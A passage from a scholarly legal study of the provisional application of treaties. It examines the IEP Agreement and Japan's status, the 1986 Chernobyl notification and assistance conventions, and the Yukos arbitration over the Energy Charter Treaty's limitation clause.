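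Belgium's records support the account in Scott's main text. Belgium registered the treaty in 1977, and a footnote in the United Nations Treaty Series lists the states that had notified their consent, with dates. Ten had done so by 9 January 1976, and three more followed that year. Japan is not among them. Belgium received the notifications, so it is very unlikely to have left out one from the group's second-largest oil consumer.

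Most likely, Japan sent Belgium a notice under Article 13(b) on 30 April 1975, and later tables recorded it as a consent to the treaty. The date fits this explanation because Japan's provisional application was due to lapse the next day unless Japan ratified or obtained an extension, and the notice would have kept Japan in the agency. If this is right, Luxembourg was the only country to ratify by the deadline, and the tables' entry-into-force date for Japan is wrong.

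Japan's route shows how far a binding decision of an existing organisation can replace a treaty. Article 13(b) let a signatory do without ratification permanently, whereas provisional application only postponed it. Japan also could no longer cite its national legislation as an excuse for not applying the agreement, because the article put Japan in the same position as a country that had ratified.

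The founders could offer this route only because the OECD could already bind its members, energy fell within its work, and no member was willing to veto the new agency. They also had to write the whole programme into a decision of the agency, so that the decision would still bind a country that left the treaty. A group of states without a suitable organisation would first have had to create one, normally by a treaty that itself needed ratification.

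### Why entry into force waited for the United States

Under Article 67(2), the treaty would enter into force ten days after at least six states, together holding at least 60 per cent of the voting weights, had consented. The United Kingdom became the sixth state on 30 October 1975 if Japan is counted; otherwise, Spain became the sixth on 17 November. On either count, the first six states held less than 60 per cent of the voting weights, so the treaty could not yet enter into force.

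Article 62 gives each member three votes and divides another 100 among the members according to their oil consumption in 1973. The sixteen signatories therefore had 148 votes in total, and 60 per cent of that was 89, rounded up. Scott reports that the eleven states that had consented by 9 January 1976, including Japan and the United States, held 121 votes.

The American share can be worked out from a later version of the table, which was still based on 1973 consumption. In 1992, after six more countries had joined, the United States held 44 of the 100 consumption votes and the sixteen original signatories together held 92. Among the original sixteen, the United States would therefore have had about 48 consumption votes, or 51 votes in all. The same method gives Japan a total of 18.

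| States that had consented | Votes if Japan counts | Votes if Japan does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Before the United States | 70 (47%) | 52 (35%) |
| With the United States | 121 (82%) | 103 (70%) |

The earlier consents therefore fell well short of 60 per cent, and the American one took the total past that mark with or without Japan. The uncertainty about Japan therefore does not affect the date the treaty entered into force. New Zealand's provisional accession in 1975 does not affect it either, because it added only three votes.

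The founders had chosen 60 per cent for the Board's ordinary majority so that neither the United States nor the European Community's members could pass or block a decision alone. The same figure gave the United States more power when used as the threshold for entry into force. If Japan's notice did not count as consent, the fourteen signatories other than Japan and the United States held only about 79 votes, and the treaty could not have entered into force without the Americans. Provisional application made this much less serious, because the other members could run the agency for fourteen months while they waited for the United States, which joined by executive agreement, without a Senate vote on a treaty.

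### Turkey's six and a half years

Turkey applied the agreement provisionally for almost six and a half years, from November 1974 until May 1981, and Italy did so for more than three years. Both needed the Board to keep extending their deadlines.

Scott says that the Board granted extensions of about three to six months at a time. It usually asked the government to explain the delay and finish its procedures as soon as possible, and promised to review the matter at an early meeting. With extensions that short, Turkey must have needed at least about a dozen.

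The deadline made governments keep explaining why they had not ratified, but it could not compel them to do so because the only penalty was to let provisional application lapse. A country that lapsed would normally have left the agency as well, and the other members would have lost a partner in the sharing scheme only because it was slow to ratify, so it is not surprising that a majority always preferred to extend the deadline.

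Turkey's status did not prevent its representative from becoming a vice-chairman of the Governing Board in February 1981, two months before Turkey consented to be bound. Turkey could also have left more easily than the countries that had ratified. It could have left at any time on 60 days' notice by announcing that it would not ratify. Under Article 69, members for which the treaty was in force could not give notice to withdraw until November 1977 and then had to wait another twelve months, so even Luxembourg, the most punctual signatory, could not leave until late 1978.

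### Whether the arrangement was ever put to the test

Scott writes that the signatories were fully able to meet their obligations during the provisional period, including their financial ones, and that no member ever needed to excuse a failure to perform by saying it lacked the necessary legislation. He was writing the agency's official history, but he knew its files well, and nothing in the other documents contradicts him.

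His finding applies best to the agency's ordinary work. Members attended meetings, paid contributions, set up committees and began building an information system, all of which could start in 1974 instead of 1976. Governments can usually do such things without new laws. They are more likely to need legal powers to ration fuel or direct oil companies to send cargoes abroad, and the IEP Agreement required these measures only in an emergency.

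No such emergency came before the treaty entered into force. The agency could not have divided up oil without emergency data from oil companies, which it collected in only two real or threatened disruptions in its first twenty years, in 1979–81 and 1990–91. The Board adopted its emergency manual in May 1976, four months after entry into force. If a serious shortage had struck in 1975, the members would have been bound to share oil without an agreed manual for doing it.

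Some of them might have lacked the legal powers too. Scott says that in practice members had to have their implementing laws in place before they ratified, which suggests that at least some of the slower ones were still working on those laws. New Zealand, for example, joined provisionally in March 1975, but it didn't pass its *International Energy Agreement Act 1976* until the following year. The Act's stated purpose was to give the government powers "to enable New Zealand to carry out its obligations". If the sharing system had started in the meantime, New Zealand might well have needed the excuse that Article 68 offered.

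The oil crisis of 1979–81 came closer to testing provisional application, because Turkey was still applying the treaty provisionally and Portugal joined on the same basis in May 1980. But the members' decisions that the IEA reprints from those years concern import ceilings, stock policies and oil purchases, and none of them starts the sharing system. Neither Turkey nor Portugal had to find out whether its existing laws would let it give up oil to another country.

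## The 1986 Chernobyl conventions: binding by signature, with optional provisional application

States adopted two treaties within five months of the Chernobyl accident and brought one of them into force a month later. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (the Notification Convention) requires a country to warn others when an accident may send radioactive material across its borders. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency (the Assistance Convention) sets the terms for requesting and providing help.

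The IEP Agreement had required every signatory to apply it provisionally. The 1986 conventions let each state consent to be bound by signing, sign and ratify later, or sign and declare that it would apply the convention provisionally until it was bound.

### Five months from accident to adoption

The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not admit this publicly until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear power station detected the fallout. On 5 May the leaders of seven large industrial democracies, meeting in Tokyo, called for a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents. On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international system of early warning.

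The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that it is not diverted to weapons, hosted the negotiations. Its Board of Governors decided on 21 May to have government experts draft the two conventions, and the experts met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and finished both drafts. The IAEA's General Conference, which includes every member state, opened a special session on 24 September and adopted both texts on 26 September, 153 days after the explosion. States began signing the same day. Flakus and Johnson (1998), in *Binding Agreements for Nuclear Safety*, call this a "very short time span".

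The experts could draw on two sets of non-binding guidelines that the IAEA had prepared in 1983 and 1984, one on mutual assistance in a nuclear emergency and one on which accidents to report and what information to exchange. The preamble to the Assistance Convention (United Nations Treaty Series, *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986) refers to the guidelines on assistance.

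The IAEA also supplied a meeting place and a legal staff, although it has acknowledged that its Statute does not expressly mention drafting conventions. It could not use the OECD's method because its General Conference has no power to impose such duties on members by decision, so new obligations needed a treaty.

### What the drafters left out

The drafters avoided several subjects that would have taken much longer to settle, the most contentious of which was nuclear weapons. Article 1 of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1986) covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", fuel and waste facilities, transport, and some uses of radioactive isotopes. It does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons or releases from weapons tests. Under Article 3, states "may" report other accidents.

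The five nuclear-weapon states filled the gap with voluntary assurances. The British energy secretary, for example, told the special session that the United Kingdom would in practice report an accident to military equipment that had similar effects abroad. India signed because of these assurances but complained that the treaty should have covered every source, civil or military. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1989), a circular that collects the declarations on both conventions, includes India's statement. Italy objected to another limit and wanted governments to report every accident, even one with no effects abroad.

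Other omissions attracted less comment. The convention requires a government to notify others "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours. It does not define what level of radiation is significant for another state, so the country where the accident happens judges this first. Neither convention requires that country to pay for damage abroad, such as crops that foreign farmers had to destroy.

The drafters also let states opt out of clauses they could not agree on. Under Article 11 of the Notification Convention, one side can take an unresolved dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any state can exclude this by declaration. Thirteen of the states that signed in September 1986, including the United States, the Soviet Union, France and China, made this declaration when they signed.

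It is hard to prove that these omissions saved time, since nobody tried to negotiate the stronger version. But India's objection suggests that the experts would have needed all five nuclear-weapon states to accept a legal duty to report accidents with their arsenals, in a meeting that lasted less than four weeks.

### Consent by signature and a threshold of three

The two conventions have the same entry clauses, in Article 12 of the Notification Convention and Article 14 of the Assistance Convention. A state can consent to be bound by signature alone, by ratifying after a signature "made subject to ratification", or by acceding without having signed. Each convention enters into force thirty days after three states have consented, and for each later state, thirty days after that state consents.

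Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway signed the Notification Convention definitively on the first day. Their signatures met the threshold, and the treaty entered into force after thirty full days, on 27 October 1986.

Of the 72 states that signed the Notification Convention, only one more, Malaysia, signed definitively, in September 1987. Definitive signature did not directly save the other 68 any time, but it meant there was a treaty in force for them to join.

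Clauses like these are hard to apply when the signature page doesn't show whether a signature is subject to ratification. Read literally, Article 12 makes a signature binding unless the state makes it subject to ratification. The United Kingdom, Sweden and a few others wrote that condition beside their signatures, but most states wrote nothing. Denmark's entry looks just like Belgium's, yet the IAEA, as depositary, treated Denmark as bound in 1986 and Belgium as bound only after it ratified in 1999. The IAEA must have relied on other documents, probably the signatories' full powers or covering letters. It seems to have presumed that a signature was subject to ratification unless the state said otherwise, as the UN Secretary-General does.

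A higher threshold would have delayed the Notification Convention's entry into force less than one might expect. According to the IAEA's 1989 list, the tenth consent came in March 1987 and the twentieth in December 1987, so a threshold of ten would have added about five and a half months and a threshold of twenty less than fifteen. Requiring particular states to consent would have caused a much longer delay. If the treaty had needed all five nuclear-weapon states, it would not have entered into force until March 1990.

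### Why the Assistance Convention took four months longer

Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway also signed the Assistance Convention on 26 September 1986, but only Norway's signature was definitive. The Soviet Union ratified on 23 December, and the Byelorussian and Ukrainian Soviet republics ratified on 26 January 1987. The convention entered into force on 26 February.

Byelorussia and Ukraine had their own seats at the United Nations and the IAEA, but Moscow controlled their foreign policy. So two governments, in Oslo and Moscow, had met the threshold of three states. Still, the two republics were useful first parties, because Chernobyl is in Ukraine and much of the fallout had landed in Byelorussia.

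A plausible explanation for the delay is that the Assistance Convention requires more of national law. To carry out the Notification Convention, a government mainly has to name a contact point, send a warning and pass on measurements. Ministries can usually do this without a new law.

The Assistance Convention affects the rights of private people. Suppose Norway asks Denmark to send a radiation team, and the team's truck injures a pedestrian in Norway. Under Article 8(2), Norway must exempt the team from tax and give it immunity from arrest and from Norwegian courts for acts done in the course of its duties. Under Article 10(2), Norway may not sue Denmark over harm caused in giving the help. Norway must also handle the pedestrian's claim itself, protect Denmark against the cost, and compensate Denmark if team members are hurt. The article makes an exception for wilful misconduct. A government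 that gives away its citizens' right to sue will often need its parliament's approval.

Norway's signature supports this explanation. Norway accepted the convention at once but opted out of the parts of Article 8(2) on immunity from civil proceedings and exemption from taxes and duties.

The later record also supports this. By July 1989 the Notification Convention had 39 parties and the Assistance Convention 34. Austria, Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Yugoslavia had joined only the Notification Convention, and no state had joined only the Assistance Convention. Finland approved the Notification Convention in December 1986 but did not approve the Assistance Convention until November 1990. When Austria and Finland joined the Assistance Convention, both declared that they would not apply its Article 10(2) in cases of gross negligence, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of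 a Nuclear Accident* (1997), a later edition of the circular. Denmark had still not consented to the Assistance Convention at the end of 1996.

Some of the evidence counts against this explanation. Any state could opt out of Articles 8(2), 8(3) and 10(2), so Denmark could have signed definitively on the same terms as Norway. When Czechoslovakia ratified in August 1988, it opted out only of compulsory dispute settlement, so it apparently had no lasting objection to the immunities or the liability rules and may simply have needed time to approve them. The United States, France, West Germany, the United Kingdom, China and Japan each consented to both conventions on the same day, so the extra clauses did not lead them to consent to one later than the other.

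The clauses on immunity and liability therefore probably explain Denmark's choice, but they explain Czechoslovakia's less well. Neither government gave its reasons in its declarations.

### In force, but for whom?

On 27 October 1986 the Notification Convention bound three states, of which only Czechoslovakia had nuclear power stations. Article 2 requires a party to warn every state that an accident may affect, whether or not that state has joined, so Czechoslovakia's consent also benefited neighbouring Austria and West Germany before either was bound. The treaty did not yet bind the Soviet Union, whose silence about the Chernobyl accident had prompted it.

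The dates in the table come from the IAEA's lists and, for Belgium and Luxembourg, from the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The third column shows the number of days from 26 September 1986 until the treaty entered into force for each state.

| State | Notification Convention in force | Days | Declared provisional application? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia, Denmark, Norway | 27 October 1986 | 31 | No |
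| Soviet Union | 24 January 1987 | 120 | Yes |
| Japan | 10 July 1987 | 287 | No |
| China | 11 October 1987 | 380 | Yes |
| United States | 20 October 1988 | 755 | No |
| France | 6 April 1989 | 923 | No |
| West Germany | 15 October 1989 | 1,115 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 12 March 1990 | 1,263 | Yes |
| Greece | 7 July 1991 | 1,745 | Yes |
| Netherlands | 24 October 1991 | 1,854 | Yes |
| Belgium | 4 February 1999 | 4,514 | No |
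| Luxembourg | 27 October 2000 | 5,145 | No |

The Soviet Union was among the quickest to join the treaty. Several of the countries that had complained about its silence took two or three years to accept a duty to report their own accidents. Belgium, which had several power reactors close to its borders, took more than twelve years. Luxembourg, which had been the quickest to ratify the IEP Agreement, took fourteen years, although it had no reactors and would mostly receive warnings under the treaty.

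The Notification Convention has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. The agency's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* lists 131 parties to the Assistance Convention, which the IAEA was still inviting states to join at a treaty event in September 2025.

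### What the states that applied the conventions provisionally promised

Under Article 13 of the Notification Convention and Article 15 of the Assistance Convention, a state may declare, at signature or at any later time before the convention enters into force for it, that it will apply the convention provisionally. Neither article includes a time limit or rules for ending provisional application.

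Twelve states made declarations for both conventions when they signed: Bulgaria, Byelorussia, China, East Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, North Korea, Poland, the Soviet Union, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and West Germany. Algeria followed in September 1987.

For the first few months, these declarations covered many more reactors than entry into force did. In October 1986 the treaty did not bind Bulgaria, East Germany, the Netherlands, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom or West Germany, all of which had working nuclear power stations.

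The governments did not all promise the same thing.

| State | When provisional application would start | Conditions and exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | On signature | Compulsory dispute settlement excluded |
| China | Not stated | Compulsory dispute settlement excluded; Article 10(2) of the Assistance Convention excluded for gross negligence |
| West Germany | On signature | "in accordance with the law applicable in the Federal Republic of Germany" |
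| United Kingdom | On signature | "to the extent permitted by its existing laws, regulations and administrative arrangements" |
| Greece | Not stated | "within the framework of the existing internal legislation" |
| Poland | When the convention entered into force | Compulsory dispute settlement excluded |
| Netherlands | Thirty days after signature, if the convention applied to at least one other state | Article 10(2) of the Assistance Convention excluded |

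The Soviet Union made the plainest declaration. It said it would apply both conventions from signature until they entered into force for it, and did not mention its national law. China said it accepted the provisional application clause because of "the urgency of the question of nuclear safety".

Poland's declaration took effect later than its neighbours'. It covered the period "between its entry into force and ratification", which presumably means the convention's general entry into force. Poland's promise therefore began on 27 October 1986 for notification and 26 February 1987 for assistance. Taken literally, it also ended when Poland ratified on 24 March 1988, a month before the Notification Convention became binding on Poland. The Byelorussian and Ukrainian declarations have the same gap, because they too ran only "until" ratification. The gap was probably unintended, and drafters can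 easily avoid it by referring to entry into force for the state, as the Soviet declaration did.

The Netherlands promised to apply each convention provisionally only if at least one other state was also bound by it, through either entry into force or a declaration of provisional application. The Soviet and West German declarations met that condition on the first day. The Dutch Treaty Database gives 27 October 1986 as the start of Dutch provisional application of the Notification Convention.

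The Dutch government also excluded Article 10(2) of the Assistance Convention, on claims and compensation, from its provisional application. The treaty allowed states to opt out of that paragraph permanently, but the IAEA's list shows no reservation by the Netherlands when it accepted the convention in September 1991. The government was apparently willing to accept the liability rules only after completing its domestic procedures. That distinction fits Dutch law on provisional application, which is covered later with that of Germany and the United States.

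Gómez-Robledo found no reservations to provisional application, but the Polish and Dutch declarations come close to being reservations. So does East Germany's, in which it promised to apply the conventions provisionally but refused compulsory dispute settlement. These states could also be seen as choosing to apply only part of the treaty, which Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows. On either reading, they used their declarations to exclude clauses they did not want to apply yet.

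### The large nuclear states that made no declaration

The United States and France, then the two largest producers of nuclear electricity, did not declare provisional application, and neither did Canada or Japan. This mattered little for Japan, because it signed in March 1987 and accepted both conventions three months later.

The United States had no binding duty under the convention to report a reactor accident until just over two years after signing, and France had none for two and a half years. As signatories, both had to refrain from defeating the convention's purpose, and they had given political assurances about accidents outside its scope. Both would almost certainly have warned their neighbours. But the two countries were the largest Western producers of nuclear power, and neither accepted the duty provisionally when it signed, as the Soviet Union did. Because provisional application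 was optional, the states that a drafter might most want to include could decline it.

The automatic clause in the IEP Agreement avoided this and worked for sixteen allies. But in 1986 the organisers wanted as many signatures as possible, and a similar clause might have driven away governments that had constitutional difficulties with applying a treaty before it was approved.

### North Korea's declaration after forty years

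North Korea signed both conventions on 29 September 1986 and declared that it would apply them provisionally "in view of the urgency of the question of nuclear safety". It has ratified neither. For the Notification Convention, the Dutch Treaty Database, which includes changes up to January 2026, lists North Korea's signature and declaration but no consent, renunciation or termination.

North Korea left the IAEA in June 1994, but this did not cancel its signature or its declaration, because the conventions are open to all states, not only IAEA members. Under Article 25(2) of the Vienna Convention, a state normally ends provisional application by telling the depositary that it does not intend to become a party. These registers show no sign that North Korea has done so.

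Whether North Korea still has a duty therefore depends on the original legal effect of its declaration. South Korea has been a party to both conventions since July 1990. If a reactor at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex released a radioactive cloud, South Korea could cite the Commission's Guide to argue that the North had a legal duty to warn it. The North could answer that a promise made in 1986 for reasons of urgency cannot last indefinitely, but neither Article 13 nor the Guide sets an expiry date. North Korea's six nuclear tests do not raise this question, because the notification convention does not cover weapons tests.

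The official registers are of limited help in establishing who has applied the conventions provisionally. The Dutch register gives a starting date for Germany, Greece and Belarus, but none for North Korea, China, Bulgaria or Poland, which made declarations at the same time. Because the IEP Agreement set deadlines, its Governing Board had to keep track of who was still applying it provisionally, but nobody has had to do that for the Chernobyl conventions.

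Even a state with no dispute with the IAEA can apply a convention provisionally for a long time. Algeria declared provisional application of the Notification Convention in September 1987, and the convention did not enter into force for it until February 2004.

### The depositary's view that declarations had only "de facto" effect

The IAEA told the United Nations that a declaration under Article 13 of the Notification Convention had "only the effect of a de facto application", because the convention "does not provide for provisional entry into force". The United Nations Treaty Series printed this as a footnote to that convention, with a similar footnote to the Assistance Convention. On this view, a state that made a declaration would follow the convention in practice but could stop without breaking a treaty obligation.

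In 2021 the International Law Commission took the opposite position in Guideline 6, which treats provisional application as binding by default. The Commission meant this mainly as a statement of existing law, so it is also relevant to the 1986 declarations.

The IAEA relied on the distinction between provisional entry into force and provisional application, but the states that adopted Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties never agreed that this distinction made provisional application non-binding. A treaty can therefore let states take on provisional duties even if it has no provision for provisional entry into force.

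A better argument for the IAEA's view is that each declaration was unilateral. Article 13 says only that a state "may" make one. No other state had to accept the declaration, promise anything in return or even sign the convention. If provisional application rests on an agreement between states, it is unclear what that agreement was.

The answer is probably in Article 13 itself. The states that adopted the convention agreed that any of them could start provisional application by declaration, and procedural clauses of this kind apply from adoption. Each declaration therefore used a procedure the other states had already accepted. The Arms Trade Treaty has a similar clause, and the Commission treats such clauses as an ordinary route to provisional application.

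The declarations also fit the Commission's view better. Byelorussia and Ukraine each said they accepted "provisionally the obligations" under the conventions, which is an odd way to describe a voluntary practice. The British, Greek and West German governments limited their promises to what national law allowed, and the Dutch excluded the liability rules. A government has less reason to set such limits if it thinks it can stop applying the conventions whenever it likes, although a cautious legal adviser might add them anyway.

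The IAEA also could not settle the matter for the states concerned, because a depositary's opinion of a declaration's legal effect does not bind the government that made it. The Commission's default rule would not apply if the states had agreed in 1986 that their declarations would not be binding. But the two footnotes attribute the view only to the IAEA and mention no such agreement.

The Commission's view is therefore legally stronger, but it came 35 years too late to help anyone decide how far to rely on a declaration. A government that looked up the treaty in the late 1980s would have read in the official publication that the declarations had only practical effect.

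The difference may not have mattered much for notification, because a warning takes little effort to send and a government that hid another Chernobyl would face worse consequences than a legal claim. It mattered more for assistance. Suppose Greece had asked West Germany for a medical team in 1988, when both were applying the Assistance Convention provisionally. Before sending anyone, West Germany would have wanted to know whether Greece had to protect the team from lawsuits or had only said it would do so within its existing laws. The sensible course would have been to agree on the terms again before the team left, which would have caused the delay the convention was meant to avoid.

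### Whether an accident tested the declarations

No accident clearly tested them. The nearest case came within days, on 3 October 1986, when an explosion and fire broke out on the K-219, a nuclear-powered Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles, in the Atlantic east of Bermuda. It sank on 6 October, and the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's leading body, discussed the loss the same day (Kudrik, 2003). Kudrik (1997), writing for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, traces the sinking to a missile-tube explosion whose cause remained disputed.

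The Soviet Union had been applying the Notification Convention provisionally for a week when the fire began. Moscow told Washington and announced the accident publicly on 4 October, far sooner than it had admitted the full scale of Chernobyl. It is unclear whether anyone treated this as a notification under the convention.

It is also doubtful that the convention required one. Article 1 covers any nuclear reactor, wherever it is, so it includes submarine reactors but not nuclear missiles. The duty also depends on a release that could cross a border and be significant for another state, and it is unclear how that applies to a wreck on the floor of the open ocean.

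Even on the Commission's view, the United States probably could not have complained if the Soviet Union had stayed silent. The convention was not yet in force, and the United States had not declared provisional application, so neither state owed the other anything under the treaty. The United Kingdom, which governs Bermuda and had made a declaration, would have had a better case. Embarrassment over Chernobyl and the summit between Gorbachev and President Reagan, due to open in Iceland on 11 October, better explain the Soviet Union's openness.

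Brazil had used neither shortcut when it suffered the first serious radiological emergency after both treaties were in force. In September 1987, scrap collectors in Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine and spread radioactive caesium through the city. Four people died. Brazil had signed both conventions a year earlier, but it had not declared provisional application and did not ratify until December 1990.

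Brazil asked the IAEA for help, and foreign governments sent specialists even though they had no treaty promise from Brazil about immunity or liability. Brazil could ask without being bound by the Assistance Convention because, under Article 2(6), the agency responds to requests from its member states as well as from parties.

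## Clauses that limit provisional application to what national law allows

Greece and West Germany declared that they would apply the Chernobyl conventions provisionally, but only as far as their national law allowed. The IEP Agreement set a similar limit for all its signatories. Such a limitation clause lets a government accept provisional application before its lawyers have checked every provision against national law, but other states may not know how much the government has accepted. Russia and the former shareholders of the oil company Yukos fought over one such clause in a case that lasted two decades and left Russia owing more than $65 billion.

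### Why a state normally cannot plead its own law

Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state cannot use its national law to justify failing to perform a treaty. Guideline 10 applies the same rule to provisional application. Otherwise, a state could free itself from any treaty by passing a law against it. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, the rule covers all national law, not only a state's rules on treaties.

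Article 46 deals with a different question, whether the state validly consented. Suppose a foreign minister signs a treaty that applies provisionally from signature, but the country's constitution required a parliamentary vote first. The state is normally still bound. It can invalidate its consent only if the violation was "manifest" and concerned a rule of "fundamental importance" about who may conclude treaties. A violation is manifest if it would be objectively evident to any state acting in good faith and following normal practice. Guideline 11 applies the same test to provisional application.

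This test is hard to meet, because a government that deals with the right minister in the usual way has little reason to study the other country's constitution. In the Yukos case, Martti Koskenniemi, an expert witness for Russia, argued that a government should not be able to bind its state internationally in breach of its constitution. James Crawford, who gave evidence for the shareholders, replied that each state is responsible for following its own procedures and that outsiders acting in good faith need protection.

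States can avoid conflicts between provisional application and their national law by agreeing on limits beforehand. According to Mik, Guatemala, Costa Rica, Cameroon, Greece, Uruguay, Canada and Colombia were among the states that raised constitutional objections to provisional application at the Vienna Conference. A limitation clause answers such objections, and Guideline 12 preserves states' right to agree on one. The limits can concern the substance of the treaty or the procedure for accepting it. They need no separate agreement, but they must be clear enough from the treaty itself or from any other agreement that starts provisional application.

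A limitation clause changes what the state has promised, rather than creating an exception to Article 27. Suppose a treaty requires each state to admit foreign inspectors to its power stations, and one signatory has a security law that bans them. Without a limitation clause, the signatory breaks the treaty if it turns the inspectors away, and the security law is no excuse. With the clause, it may never have promised to admit them, in which case turning them away is not a breach. Whether that is the right result depends on what must be consistent with national law, which the Energy Charter Treaty did not make clear.

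### The clause that Russia signed

Article 45(1) of the Energy Charter Treaty commits every signatory to apply the treaty provisionally, but only "to the extent that such provisional application is not inconsistent" with the signatory's national law, from the constitution down to ordinary regulations. Separately, Article 45(2) allows a state to declare, when signing, that it cannot accept provisional application. Most of the treaty then does not bind that state for the time being, but neither the state nor its investors can claim the benefits of provisional application from other signatories.

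Twelve states made that declaration, including Australia, Japan, Norway and Switzerland. Russia signed on 17 December 1994 without making any declaration, and never ratified the treaty.

Between 2003 and 2006, the Russian authorities imposed huge tax demands on Yukos, then the country's largest oil company, and auctioned off its main production business. Yukos went bankrupt in August 2006. Three companies registered in Cyprus and the Isle of Man, which together had owned more than 60 per cent of its shares, claimed that Russia had expropriated their investment. They brought their claims under Article 26 of the treaty, in which each party gives its "unconditional consent" to international arbitration of such disputes.

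Russia had consented to the arbitration if it was provisionally applying Article 26. But if the limitation clause excluded that article, the arbitrators had no power to hear the case, however badly Russia had treated Yukos.

### All of the treaty or none of it

Three arbitrators decided this question in an interim award on 30 November 2009. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administered the proceedings in The Hague, publishes the award.

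They first had to decide whether Russia could use the limitation clause when it had never told anyone it meant to. The shareholders argued that a state had to announce any inconsistency with its own law, either through the formal declaration in Article 45(2) or in some other way. They said that other governments could not be expected to know that law, and that Russia had strongly supported provisional application throughout the negotiations.

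The tribunal rejected this. Under Article 45(2), a state "may" make a declaration, and nothing in Article 45(1) requires one. Six states had relied on the limitation clause without making the formal declaration, and two of them, Luxembourg and Turkey, had made no declaration of any kind when they signed. The tribunal accepted that negotiators had stressed openness but would not read into the treaty a duty they had left out.

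The shareholders also invoked estoppel, a principle that can stop a state from contradicting its earlier conduct when others have relied on that conduct to their detriment. The tribunal found that Russia's support for provisional application had never clearly ruled out later relying on the limitation clause. Russia could therefore raise an inconsistency with its national law for the first time more than ten years after signing.

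Russia then lost on the meaning of the clause. It wanted the tribunal to compare each provision with Russian law and leave out those that conflicted. On this article-by-article reading, Russia might have to apply most of the treaty but not Article 26. The shareholders argued for a whole-treaty reading, under which Russia had to apply every provision if its law allowed provisional application at all.

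The wording partly supports each side. "To the extent that" suggests a matter of degree, and Russia pointed out that drafters who wanted all or nothing would have written "if". It also doubted that anyone had expected a mere regulation to block a whole treaty. The shareholders relied on the words "such provisional application", which seem to refer to the practice of applying the treaty early, not to the content of its articles. They added that the treaty had a separate system of transitional exemptions for states that needed time to adapt their laws, and that Russia had used it.

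The tribunal adopted the whole-treaty reading, mainly because it thought that letting Russia adjust or eliminate its obligation according to its own laws would undermine the principle that provisional application is binding (Giorgetti, 2010, *The Yukos Interim Awards on Jurisdiction and Admissibility Confirms Provisional Application*). The tribunal then found that Russian law did allow provisional application, partly because Russia was applying 45 treaties provisionally at the time. Russia therefore had to apply the entire treaty, including Article 26.

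Giorgetti welcomed the award as well reasoned, but this part of it is open to question. A state that has accepted only a limited obligation does not undermine treaties by staying within that limit. The International Law Commission later cited Article 45 as an example of a provision that makes provisional application "conditional on the non-violation of the internal law of the State". This suggests that the general rule against pleading national law cannot settle the matter, though it does not show which reading is correct.

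In July 2014 the same tribunal found that Russia had used the tax measures to bankrupt Yukos, take its assets and remove its chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, as a potential rival to President Putin. It awarded the three companies about $40.0 billion, $8.2 billion and $1.8 billion, or $50.0 billion in total.

### What the Dutch courts decided

Because the arbitration had taken place in The Hague, Russia could ask the Dutch courts to set the awards aside for lack of a valid arbitration agreement. The courts decided this question without deferring to the arbitrators.

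Russia won at first instance, in The Hague District Court, on 20 April 2016. According to the court's summary, *Arbitration awards on multi-billion claims against Russia quashed* (2016), the court adopted the article-by-article reading and regarded the Yukos case as a dispute about the state's public powers, such as taxation. It found that under Russian law such a dispute could go to arbitration only if legislation provided for it. Russia's parliament had passed no such legislation and had not ratified the treaty, so Article 26 did not apply provisionally and the tribunal had lacked jurisdiction.

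This was a demanding version of the article-by-article reading, because Russia had to show only that its law did not provide for the arbitration, not that its law prohibited it.

The Hague Court of Appeal reinstated the awards on 18 February 2020, as reported in *Russian Federation loses appeal concerning the Yukos arbitration*. It relied on an argument that the shareholders had first made on appeal, rather than on the tribunal's reasoning. Under this category reading, a state can exclude a provision from provisional application only if its national law bars provisional application of that type of provision. A law that conflicts with what the provision requires is not enough. Russia had not shown that its law barred the provisional application of arbitration clauses.

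The Court of Appeal also concluded that Russia would lose even on its own article-by-article reading. Russia's foreign investment laws of 1991 and 1999 expressly allowed international arbitration of investment disputes, so Article 26 did not conflict with Russian law.

On 5 November 2021, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021) said that the category reading of the limitation clause appeared to be correct, but did not finally adopt it. The tribunal, the District Court and the Court of Appeal had each understood the clause differently, so its meaning was not beyond doubt. If the case had depended on that meaning, the Supreme Court would have had to ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to interpret the clause. It did not need to, because the Court of Appeal had found against Russia on Russia's own reading too.

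Russia objected that this second finding was circular, because the investment laws allowed arbitration when a treaty provided for it, and Russia had not ratified the treaty in question. The Supreme Court replied that "not inconsistent" means that the treaty and national law must not conflict, so Russian law did not need to provide for arbitration independently. If it did, investors would receive only the protection that national law already gave them, and provisional application would achieve almost nothing.

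Russia's best evidence for its view was a statement that the European Union's institutions and member states approved in December 1994, just before the signing. It said that Article 45(1) created no commitment beyond what was compatible with each signatory's existing legal order. The Supreme Court gave the statement no weight as later practice, because it came before the treaty was concluded and Russia had not shown that all the other parties shared the view. Even so, a large group of signatories apparently believed they were accepting much less than the tribunal later held Russia to.

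The table compares the three readings. The last column uses the earlier example of a signatory whose security law bans foreign inspectors, assuming its law otherwise allows provisional application.

| Reading | Who adopted it | Did Russia have to apply Article 26? | Must the signatory admit inspectors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole treaty | Arbitral tribunal, 2009 | Yes | Yes |
| Article by article | The Hague District Court, 2016 | No | No |
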